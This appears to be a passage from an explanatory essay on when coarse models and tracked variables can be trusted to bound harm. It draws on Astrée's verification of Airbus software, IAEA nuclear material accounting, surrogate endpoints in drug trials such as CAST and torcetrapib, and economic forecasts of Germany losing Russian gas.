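Airbus needed a stronger guarantee for the software that flies its aircraft. Astrée, an analyser that researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building in 2001, is designed to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large to store. In November 2003, it proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 had none. The analysis of the program's 132,000 lines took an hour and twenty minutes and produced no false alarms.

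Getting to zero alarms usually takes work. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe how they did it at Airbus for a control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, and better general settings reduced these to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from one function, which looks up two neighbouring entries in a table and divides by the difference between them. In the table they examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the function never divided by zero. But Astrée's analysis did not keep the information that the two entries were neighbours, so its range for the difference included 0, much as in the *x* − *x* example. The engineers set Astrée to consider each position in the table separately, and the total fell to 11.

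One of those 11 alarms was true. The program used a constant that was too large for its numeric type. Most compilers would have handled this without trouble, but the standard for the C programming language doesn't specify what should happen. Souyris and Delmas suggest another way to write the constant. They eventually eliminated the false alarms.

Engineers couldn't ignore the last few alarms. To decide whether an alarm is false, an engineer has to trace the program backwards from the suspect line, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Astrée also assumes that the program stops at an error, so one true alarm can hide others further on. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be unmanageable, because a program with 100,000 operations would produce 1,000 false alarms. École Normale Supérieure puts the typical rate for general-purpose analysers at 10% to 20%.

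Astrée does so much better because its designers built it for one family of programs. They built in rules for the digital filters that flight software uses to smooth its measurements, and the analysis can use the longest possible flight to limit how high the software's counters will go. Miné and Delmas report that certification authorities accept sound analysis as a reliable way to certify aircraft software, but that industrial analysers didn't yet cover C programs that carry out several tasks at once. A reviewer of hospital or economic plans would find it much harder to specialise, because the next plan may have little in common with the last.

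Even for aircraft, the guarantee covers only run-time errors. Souyris and Delmas stress that a program without such errors isn't necessarily safe. It could still steer the aircraft into the ground.

### Rejecting good plans

A bound has to allow for the worst case in each coarse state, so using it can mean rejecting many acceptable plans. Take the earlier example of contractors without administrator access, where the risk of a breach was 1% on most machines and 60% on the few with a saved login. Suppose the reviewer accepts a risk of at most 5%. A coarse model that doesn't track saved logins has to give every plan a bound of 60%, so the reviewer rejects all 1,000 plans. This prevents about 22 breaches, but 980 of the rejected plans were acceptable.

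Refining the model lets the reviewer reject far fewer plans. If the model also tracks saved logins, the bound falls to 1% for the 980 plans and stays at 60% for the other 20. The reviewer can then reject only those 20 and prevent about 12 breaches. The other 10 breaches would still occur, because each of the 980 plans is within the 5% limit and the reviewer accepts it.

When no one can find the missing fact, the reviewer must either reject useful plans or overrule the model. Overruling it once may be sensible, but a reviewer who does so routinely no longer has a bound. The planner can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the plan, for example by wiping saved logins from every machine first. That makes the plan slower or more expensive, but the reviewer can approve it without knowing which machines were dangerous.

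### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a physical version of this approach. It has to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material to make weapons, but its accounts don't contain a model of what the government wants or how it might carry out a theft. Inspectors check the country's declared plutonium and uranium in much the same way as an auditor checks cash:

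material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The method works because chemical processing can't create or destroy plutonium. The accounts would come up short whether a thief carried it out in a lunchbox or poured it down a drain. They can also reveal accidental losses. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, a broken pipe leaked into a sealed chamber for months until a discrepancy in the accounts led staff to look for the cause in 2005. The leaked liquid contained about 160 kg of plutonium.

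The difficulty is measuring the plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. (The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.) At an ordinary power station, the plutonium is inside fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid, so inspectors have to estimate the amount of plutonium from volumes and samples.

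Consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. Suppose the typical error in the yearly balance, measured as a standard deviation, is 1% of that amount, or 80 kg. Inspectors who want an honest plant to cause a false alarm in only 5% of years must set the alarm at about 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of setting it off, a thief would need to take about:

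1.645 × 80 + 1.645 × 80 ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. If someone took just 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, hardly more than if they had taken nothing. Setting the alarm threshold at 8 kg wouldn't help much, because the alarm would then go off in 46% of the years when nothing was taken.

Inspectors can do better by balancing the accounts more often. If they did it every month and the error shrank in proportion, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a sudden theft of about 22 kg. Someone who took a little each month could still stay below the alarm threshold for much longer. The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras, which are meant to detect the removal itself and don't depend on weighing what is left. Accounts alone can't limit the possible loss at a large plant tightly enough to rule out the harm that matters.

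### Uranium that was not in the accounts

IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel that Iraq had declared for its research reactors and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium with material and equipment that Iraq had never declared. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors had been checking the declared fuel.

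The accounts had been right about the declared fuel, so a more precise balance would not have exposed Iraq's programme. SLAM's kind of refinement would not have exposed it either, because SLAM adds a fact when its model allows something that the software can't do. The accounts had the opposite problem. They left out something that Iraq could do, so inspectors had no suspicious path to investigate.

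Even the declared fuel was vulnerable between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a bomb, and the war interrupted the work. The next inspection would probably have revealed that the fuel was missing, but inspections once or twice a year can only limit how much a country has taken by the time inspectors arrive.

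In 1997, the IAEA approved a new type of agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must give inspectors more information and access to more places, and inspectors can take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work. This addresses the gap that Iraq exploited, but it gives weaker assurance than accounting for a known stock of plutonium, because inspectors can't search every building in a country.

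### Proofs are becoming cheap

Finding the proof used to be a large part of the work of verifying software, and AI has made it much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which AI agents wrote in 11 days and which is 13 million lines long. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. The second team had a head start, since it received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof, but no researcher directed its work.

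Nobody has to read those millions of lines, because the agents wrote them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A reviewer can rely on a proof without being able to come up with it or even follow it, but does have to know that it proves the intended statement. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, where Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents' statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

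Plans in the real world have no such library, and a small mismatch between the model and reality can make a valid proof worthless. Designers of security protocols have found this when attackers broke systems that came with proofs. The same problem can occur in arithmetic. In ordinary algebra, (*x* + *a*) − (*x* − *a*) is always 2*a*. A short program from École Normale Supérieure does this calculation with *a* = 1, and the computer prints 134,217,728 instead of 2. Computers store only a limited number of digits, and the rounding error here is far larger than the correct answer. An analyser that used ordinary algebra would prove that the result is 2, which is false for the program as it runs. Astrée gets such cases right because its designers knew about rounding and included it in the model.

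A hospital board would have to get many such details right, and some of them are outside the software. It might ask for a proof that every order reaches a valid destination. In Spokane, that proof could well have succeeded, because the software classified the hidden queue as a valid destination. The board would have needed to ask whether every order reaches someone who will act on it, which depends on what the hospital's staff know and do.

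## Can deaths be forecast from a few measurements?

Drug regulators review plans much as a hospital board does. When a company proposes to sell a drug, the regulator decides whether it will do patients more good than harm. The outcomes that matter, such as deaths and heart attacks, can take years to appear, so trials that wait for them are long and expensive. Many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that changes sooner and that doctors expect to predict the outcome. The surrogate is the regulator's tracked variable, and the drug's other effects on the body are omitted detail. Medical researchers can test this kind of coarse model unusually well because they can record both the surrogate and the deaths in one randomised trial.

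### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate can predict deaths well among untreated patients and still be a poor guide to what a drug will do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore proposed a stricter test. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the risk of death. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a simple form of the criterion:

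P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

This is conditional irrelevance, because once the surrogate is known, the choice of treatment must make no further difference to the risk of death. Prentice also required the surrogate to be related to death, since otherwise a change in it would not help predict deaths.

A drug breaks the criterion if it affects the risk of death along a second path that bypasses the surrogate:

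```
drug ────> surrogate ────> death
  │                          ▲
  └────── second path ───────┘
```

Suppose that 10% of heart patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. (These figures are invented.) A drug cuts the share of patients with frequent extra heartbeats from 80% to 10%. Without the drug, the death rate is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%

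With the drug, a doctor who tracks only heartbeats would forecast:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6%

If the drug also harms the heart in a way that adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, the true figure is 10.6%. More patients then die than before, even though the drug steadies the heartbeat as expected.

A surrogate that meets the criterion can be hard to define even without a second path. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening by the number of women who develop "advanced" cancer instead of the number who die. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers carry almost no risk, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women die at the same rate after an advanced diagnosis.

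### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. In 1987, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a large trial of three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

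The design gave the surrogate every chance to succeed. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a first stage in which doctors gave the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. In April 1989, the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals for these two drugs, after an average of 10 months, and they break down as follows:

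| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Tracking more of the obvious warning signs would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure, angina, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal dangerous heart rhythms were about equally common in both groups. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. However, 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Since non-fatal heart attacks were no more common on the drugs, the drugs may have made heart attacks deadlier.

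The trial of moricizine continued, but it also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. Over the longer term, the two groups had similar numbers of deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed heart rhythms, and the organisers saw almost no chance of finding a benefit.

Doctors can also apply a bad result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended the trial's findings to people with quite different heart conditions, although every patient in the trial had recently had a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats.

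### Testing a surrogate on real patients

To see whether a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion, researchers can group patients by the surrogate and compare treatments within each group. Freedman and colleagues did this for cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. A trial had followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. The table shows how many had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, according to their cholesterol after one year:

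| Cholesterol (mg/dl) | Placebo | Cholestyramine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 0 of 7 | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180–230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230–280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280–330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Above 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| All | 168 of 1,918 (8.8%) | 130 of 1,888 (6.9%) |

If cholesterol were a perfect surrogate, the two percentages in each row would differ only by chance. They are equal in the largest group but not in all the others. After adjusting for cholesterol, Freedman and colleagues estimated that it explained 50% of the drug's benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%. This interval is so wide that cholesterol could be a perfect surrogate or a nearly useless one.

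The interval is so wide because the drug's total effect was only about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimate. Freedman and colleagues wanted a ratio of at least four for a clear answer. Reaching that ratio with the same drug would take about 13,000 men.

Even in a larger trial, the comparison within each row would no longer be randomised. A man whose cholesterol is 200 on placebo may be healthier in other ways than a man who needs a drug to reach 200. Statisticians have since developed methods that avoid this problem by comparing what would happen to the same people under each treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for researchers, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

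### Cholesterol, blood pressure and HIV

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would meet the criterion. One reason was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group smoked less and had lower blood pressure and cholesterol, but did not have the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Prentice suggested that the benefits might take a long time to appear and might never fully undo earlier damage.

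Much larger collections of trials have since given a better picture of two of those risk factors. *Efficacy and safety of more intensive lowering of LDL cholesterol* (Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, 2010) combined 26 trials of statins with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L by which statins lowered LDL, often called "bad" cholesterol, major vascular events such as heart attacks and strokes fell by 22% and deaths from all causes fell by 10%. A drop of 1 mmol/L is a little over a quarter of the average starting level in the trials that compared statins with a control group. The drugs had no significant effect on deaths from cancer or other non-vascular causes, so there was no sign that they also did harm that cancelled the benefit.

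In the 21 trials that compared a statin with a control, larger falls in LDL also went with larger falls in risk. Once the researchers allowed for this, the remaining differences between trials were no larger than chance would explain. A doctor could therefore use the fall in LDL to forecast reasonably well how a new statin regimen would change the number of heart attacks.

Blood pressure has a similar record. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) analysed 48 trials with 344,716 participants. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 5 mm Hg reduced major cardiovascular events by about 10%, whether or not people already had cardiovascular disease. In an earlier analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, a 10 mm Hg reduction cut these events by 20%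 and deaths from all causes by 13%.

The 123 trials also show the limits of blood pressure as a surrogate. Compared with other drugs, calcium channel blockers were better at preventing strokes but worse at preventing heart failure, while diuretics were better at preventing heart failure. A forecast from blood pressure alone would miss these differences. Lowering blood pressure also had no clear effect on kidney failure.

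In HIV, the usual surrogate is viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. Researchers pooled 16 trials of an early class of HIV drugs and analyzed the 3,146 patients who had the relevant measurements after 24 weeks. For each tenfold fall in viral load, the risk of AIDS or death was on average 51% lower. A 33% rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, was associated with a 20% lower risk.

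These figures compare patients with one another, which is easier than comparing treatments. Two pairs of treatments could produce similar differences in viral load and CD4 counts but different effects on AIDS and death. The researchers called both measurements imperfect surrogates for long-term results. The statistician Thomas Fleming made the general point that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

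Evidence on later combinations of HIV drugs is more encouraging but less precise. In one group of patients, combination therapy cut the risk of AIDS by 80%. After adjustment for viral load and CD4 count, the estimated reduction was only 19% and no longer statistically significant. The two measurements therefore seemed to account for most of the benefit, as Prentice's criterion requires, but the confidence interval for the remaining effect ran from an 82% reduction in risk to more than a threefold increase.

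### Torcetrapib

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Pfizer tested it on people at high risk of heart disease, giving half of them torcetrapib with a statin and the other half the statin alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results for 15,067 patients. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL was 72% higher and their LDL was 25% lower, both apparent improvements. But their risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher than for patients on the statin alone, and their risk of death was 58% higher. Pfizer stopped the trial after 82 patients on torcetrapib and 51 on the statin alone had died, according to MDedge.

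Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which is an obvious candidate for the second path. The evidence from other drugs makes it possible to check roughly whether this was enough. Suppose the patients' LDL started at 2.5 mmol/L, the average in the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' trials of stronger against weaker statin treatment. A 25% fall should then reduce major events by about 14%. Going by Adler and colleagues' figures, the rise in blood pressure should increase them by about 12%. Together:

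0.86 × 1.12 ≈ 0.96

A coarse model that tracked both LDL and blood pressure would therefore have forecast about 4% fewer events, even if it assumed no benefit from the higher HDL, but there were 25% more.

Researchers looked for other explanations. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Barter and colleagues saw this as evidence that the drug had effects besides blocking its intended target, but they could not rule out that blocking the target was itself harmful.

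### Why the mechanism matters

A surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another because the new drug, like torcetrapib, has side effects that the old one lacked, or because it changes the measurement without changing the disease. Cooling a thermometer in iced water, for example, lowers the reading but not the patient's fever. Raising HDL with a drug would be a little like this if HDL mostly accompanies good health instead of producing it. As with total cholesterol in the earlier example, the effect on patients depends on how a treatment changes the number.

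Prentice's definition allows for this, because it defines a surrogate only for a particular set of treatments. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but Prentice thought it unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Freedman and colleagues say that once researchers have validated a surrogate for one treatment, they may use it for others that are thought to affect the disease through the same pathway. The regulator then has to rely on a theory of how the new drug works, and such a theory can be plausible but wrong, as it was for encainide and flecainide.

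LDL is much more trustworthy than a surrogate tested with only one kind of drug, because researchers have tested it with drugs that work by different mechanisms. Statins make the liver produce less cholesterol, ezetimibe makes the gut absorb less of it, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove LDL from the blood. *Lipid-Targeted Atherosclerotic Risk Reduction in Older Adults* describes an analysis by Gencer and colleagues of 29 trials in people aged 75 and over. Major vascular events fell by 26% for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, and the benefit did not differ significantly between statins and the other drugs. But torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by yet another mechanism, did not reduce major vascular events.

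A reviewer should therefore trust a tracked variable only for the kinds of intervention it has been tested on. Suppose a hospital board has found that shorter software outages lead to fewer postponed operations and less harm. If earlier vendors shortened outages by bringing in more staff, that finding is weak evidence about a vendor who shortens them by skipping checks on the transferred patient records. Errors that those checks would have caught can harm patients even when the outage is short.

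### The surrogates that regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant full approval to a drug based on a surrogate that is "known to predict" a benefit. For a serious disease, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, a review of policy on kidney disease drugs, cites findings that more than half of all drug approvals in the US and the European Union rely on surrogates.

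In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments*, Wallach and colleagues (2024) checked the support for 37 surrogates on the FDA's list, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They looked for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients' health. They found none for 22 of the surrogates. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses, which covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation, only 10 had a strong one (at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The 50 pairings without a reported correlation had other kinds of results, and 26 of these pairings had at least one result that was statistically significant.

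A surrogate may be valid even if no meta-analysis supports it. Some diseases are too rare or progress too slowly for many large trials, and the FDA may have seen evidence from single trials. But a regulator who uses a surrogate without a meta-analysis is relying mostly on biological reasoning, as the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats did.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer drugs by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. These appraisals discussed 37 surrogates. Randomised trials supported 11 of them, observational studies supported 7, and clinical opinion supported 12. The appraisals gave no evidence for the remaining 7.

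Regulators still depend on surrogates. According to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, Ian Liu and colleagues identified 50 accelerated approvals of non-cancer products by the FDA between 2013 and 2024, and most of the main trials behind them used surrogates. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* counts 22 different surrogate or intermediate endpoints in the 82 supporting studies. Mistakes in accelerated approval can be corrected because companies can run confirmatory trials afterwards and the FDA can withdraw the product, but a reviewer whose decision is irreversible can't correct a mistake this way.

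The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* says that whether a surrogate is acceptable depends on the disease, the patients, the available treatments and the drug's mechanism of action, so being listed does not make a surrogate acceptable for every use. Joseph Ross, one of Wallach's co-authors, told RAPS that the agency could also publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or state that no studies exist. A hospital board could keep a similar record for the variables it tracks, listing which kinds of change each one has correctly predicted and which it has never been tested on.

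## Can economic losses be forecast from money flows?

Medical researchers have to test each surrogate separately, but economists can use a theorem to choose which variable to track. Under the theorem's assumptions, they need to know only an industry's sales to forecast how much the whole economy will lose when that industry gets into trouble.

### Hulten's theorem

The result goes back to Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. An industry's productivity is how much it makes from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials, and GDP is the value of everything an economy produces for final use. For a small change in one industry:

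% change in total output ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

The fraction in brackets is the industry's weight. If steelmakers have a weight of 5% and their productivity falls by 10%, the economy loses about 5% × 10% = 0.5% of its output.

If an efficient economy loses some of its steel, it loses the market value of that steel, whoever ends up going without. The last tonne is worth the same to a carmaker as to a builder, since otherwise one would have bought it from the other, so moving a tonne between them neither gains nor loses anything. This holds even though steel goes into machine tools, machine tools into car factories and cars into every other business. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) lists details that an economist might expect to need but that don't matter if the economy is efficient, including the supply chains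 on either side of the industry, the available substitutes and the speed at which workers can change jobs.

The sales figure already captures the knock-on effects because it includes sales to other businesses. A miller's flour counts once when a baker buys it and again in the price of the bread, so the industries' weights add up to more than 100%.

Hulten's theorem is a case of conditional irrelevance, because once a forecaster knows an industry's sales, knowing its network of suppliers does not improve the forecast of total output. But the theorem holds only for small changes in efficient economies, and real economies are not fully efficient. Monopolies and taxes make a good worth more to its buyers than it costs to produce, so sales no longer measure the loss. Suppliers also go out of business. Baqaee reports that when Belgian manufacturers lost 1% of their suppliers, their unit costs rose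 by about 0.3%, whereas the theorem implies no rise.

### When the loss is large

Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of GDP. Hulten's theorem therefore implies that a given fall in productivity would do the same damage in either, but few people would expect losing electricity to do as little harm as losing Walmart. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) explains that the theorem goes wrong here because a price measures the value of one more unit. For example, a hospital pays very little for oxygen and could give up one cylinder with little harm, but the price of that cylinder can't be used to predict the harm from losing half the hospital's supply.

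As a good that is hard to replace becomes scarce, people bid up its price, and the industry's weight grows. Baqaee and Farhi's correction is to average the weights before and after the shock:

loss ≈ ½ × (weight before + weight after) × fall in productivity

Suppose steel output falls by 10% and its price doubles. Spending on steel rises by 80%, so its weight goes from 5% to about 9%, and the estimated loss rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. If buyers could easily switch to aluminium, the price would hardly move, the weight would shrink and the loss would be below 0.5%. Hulten's formula is exact for shocks of any size only if changes in price and quantity always offset each other, so that the weight stays constant.

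Baqaee and Farhi applied the correction to the oil crises of the 1970s, when the price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. They estimated that world oil production fell 13% relative to its trend. Spending on oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%.

| Weight used | Estimated loss of world output |
|---|---|
| Before the crisis, 1.8% | 0.23% |
| Average of before and after, 4.7% | 0.61% |

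The correction multiplies the loss by 2.6, to 0.61%. That is still small compared with what people remember of the 1970s. US GDP alone fell by 2.5% after the first crisis. The calculation leaves out any trouble at the banks and the workers who lost their jobs because motorists had less to spend on other things.

Baqaee and Farhi could also look up the 7.6%, because the crisis was over. Someone forecasting it in 1972 would have had to predict that figure, which depends on details that Hulten's theorem seemed to make unnecessary, such as how easily factories can switch fuels and workers can move. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulated US economy of 88 industries, a large fall in productivity did far more harm in oil and gas than in retailing, although the two have similar sales.

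Using fixed weights without the correction also makes the forecast too optimistic on average, and most of all about the worst cases. Where goods are hard to replace, bad shocks reduce output more than the simple formula predicts, and good shocks raise it less. In the same simulation, with workers unable to change industries, this asymmetry lowered average output by about 0.2% over one year and 1.3% over four.

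### Germany and Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and whether it could stop became an urgent political question. Less than two weeks after the invasion, nine economists forecast in *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) that immediately ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP in the short run. The first year of the pandemic had cost it 4.5%.

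Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemicals company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't work. They feared that losing gas would shut down one industry after another. Without gas there would be no glass, without glass no bottles, and without bottles no medicine.

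The simplest model in the forecast has no supply chains at all. Output *Y* comes from gas *G* and everything else *X*, such as labour and machinery:

*Y* = [α^(1/σ) *G*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *X*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of gas in national spending, about 1%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace gas with other things. At σ = 0 it can't, and each unit of output needs a fixed amount of gas. At σ = 0.05, a doubling of the relative price of gas makes users cut the gas they burn, relative to other inputs, by only about 3%. The formula gives these losses of output:

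| Elasticity σ | 20% less gas | 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In their review of the episode, *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) stress the first column. Raising the elasticity only slightly, from zero to 0.05, cuts the loss from 20% to 2.7%. Because gas is such a small part of the economy, a little flexibility keeps it from holding back everything else.

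The second column, in which Germany has to do without 30% of its gas, is less reassuring. The model predicts a loss of 2.3%, a mild recession, if the elasticity is 0.1, and 11.3%, a depression, if it is 0.05. It is hard to measure an elasticity precisely enough to tell those two values apart, so an economist could easily use the wrong one.

Bachmann and colleagues had a second check, which used money flows instead of elasticities. It is the averaging formula again. They supposed that gas use fell by 30% and that gas's share of national spending quadrupled, from 1.2% to 4.8%. Measured in logarithms, a 30% fall is 0.36, so:

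½ × (1.2% + 4.8%) × 0.36 ≈ 1.1%

The check can also start from a forecast loss and work back to the share of spending it implies. In the simple model, the economy loses 11.3% only if the price of gas rises until gas takes up about 90% of all spending. Anyone who forecasts a collapse has to explain how that could happen, and this test is useful even to someone who knows nothing about glass furnaces. It doesn't give a conservative bound, because it relies on a judgement about which shares are plausible and on prices being free to rise.

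In a detailed model with 30 industries and 40 countries, the loss was below 0.3% because German firms could import goods that take a lot of gas to make. The largest loss in any of the models was 2.3%. Bachmann and colleagues rounded it up to 3% because they had written the paper in ten days and left out the effect of falling consumer spending on jobs. Two later studies that included this effect put the maximum loss at just under 3% and at 3.4%, so the uncalculated margin was about right.

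Other economists forecast much larger losses. In *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, Krebs (2022) forecast a loss of 3.2% to 8% from the gas shortage itself, and perhaps another 2% to 4% as demand fell. In a second scenario, where Germany easily found other gas, Krebs forecast a loss of only 1.2% to 3% from the shortage. So economists disagreed partly about how much gas would be missing, which can't be worked out from elasticities or spending shares.

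### What happened when the gas stopped

Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, compared the following nine months with earlier years. German gas use fell by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Gas's share of national spending rose from about 1% to about 4%, close to what the forecasters had assumed.

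The cascade did not happen. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by almost 20%, while the rest of industry barely declined. BASF made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, at its main German site and replaced it with ammonia from its plants abroad and from other suppliers. The executives knew far more than the economists about how a chemical plant works, and many were probably right that individual processes could not run on less gas. But a country can close a plant and import the product instead. The executives also had a reason to exaggerate, because their companies had bet heavily on Russian gas.

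This is good evidence against a collapse of 12% and weaker evidence for a loss of 1% or 2%. The forecast compared Germany without Russian gas to Germany with it, and nobody can observe how Germany would have done with the gas. The Kiel Institute estimated that the energy crisis as a whole reduced output by 4% compared with the outlook before the invasion. This estimate is above the forecast range, but it includes the effects of expensive oil, coal and electricity, which Germany would have faced anyway.

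The event also differed from the sudden stop in spring that Bachmann and colleagues had considered. Germany had until the end of August to fill its storage, and additional imports from Norway, the United States and elsewhere replaced about a third of its usual consumption. It had to cut its gas use by 20%, and the table shows how much milder that is than a 30% cut. Moll and colleagues argue that an April cut-off would have been survivable too, because Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August and still had about 160 in storage when winter ended. Their calculation shows that the gas would have lasted, but it leaves out the effect of higher prices on output.

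Luck both helped and hurt Germany's efforts to save gas in 2022. Slightly mild weather accounts for less than 13% of the gas saved. But faults at French nuclear reactors and a drought meant that power stations saved hardly any gas, though Moll and colleagues had expected them to cut their use by 45%. Their forecasts for industry and households were almost exactly right, but because of the error about power stations, Germany's total saving was 20% instead of the 25% they had expected.

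GDP can also miss losses that a reviewer might care about more. German real wages fell further in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950. A government could use the forecast to judge whether the economy would survive, but it needed a different model to judge whether people could pay their bills.

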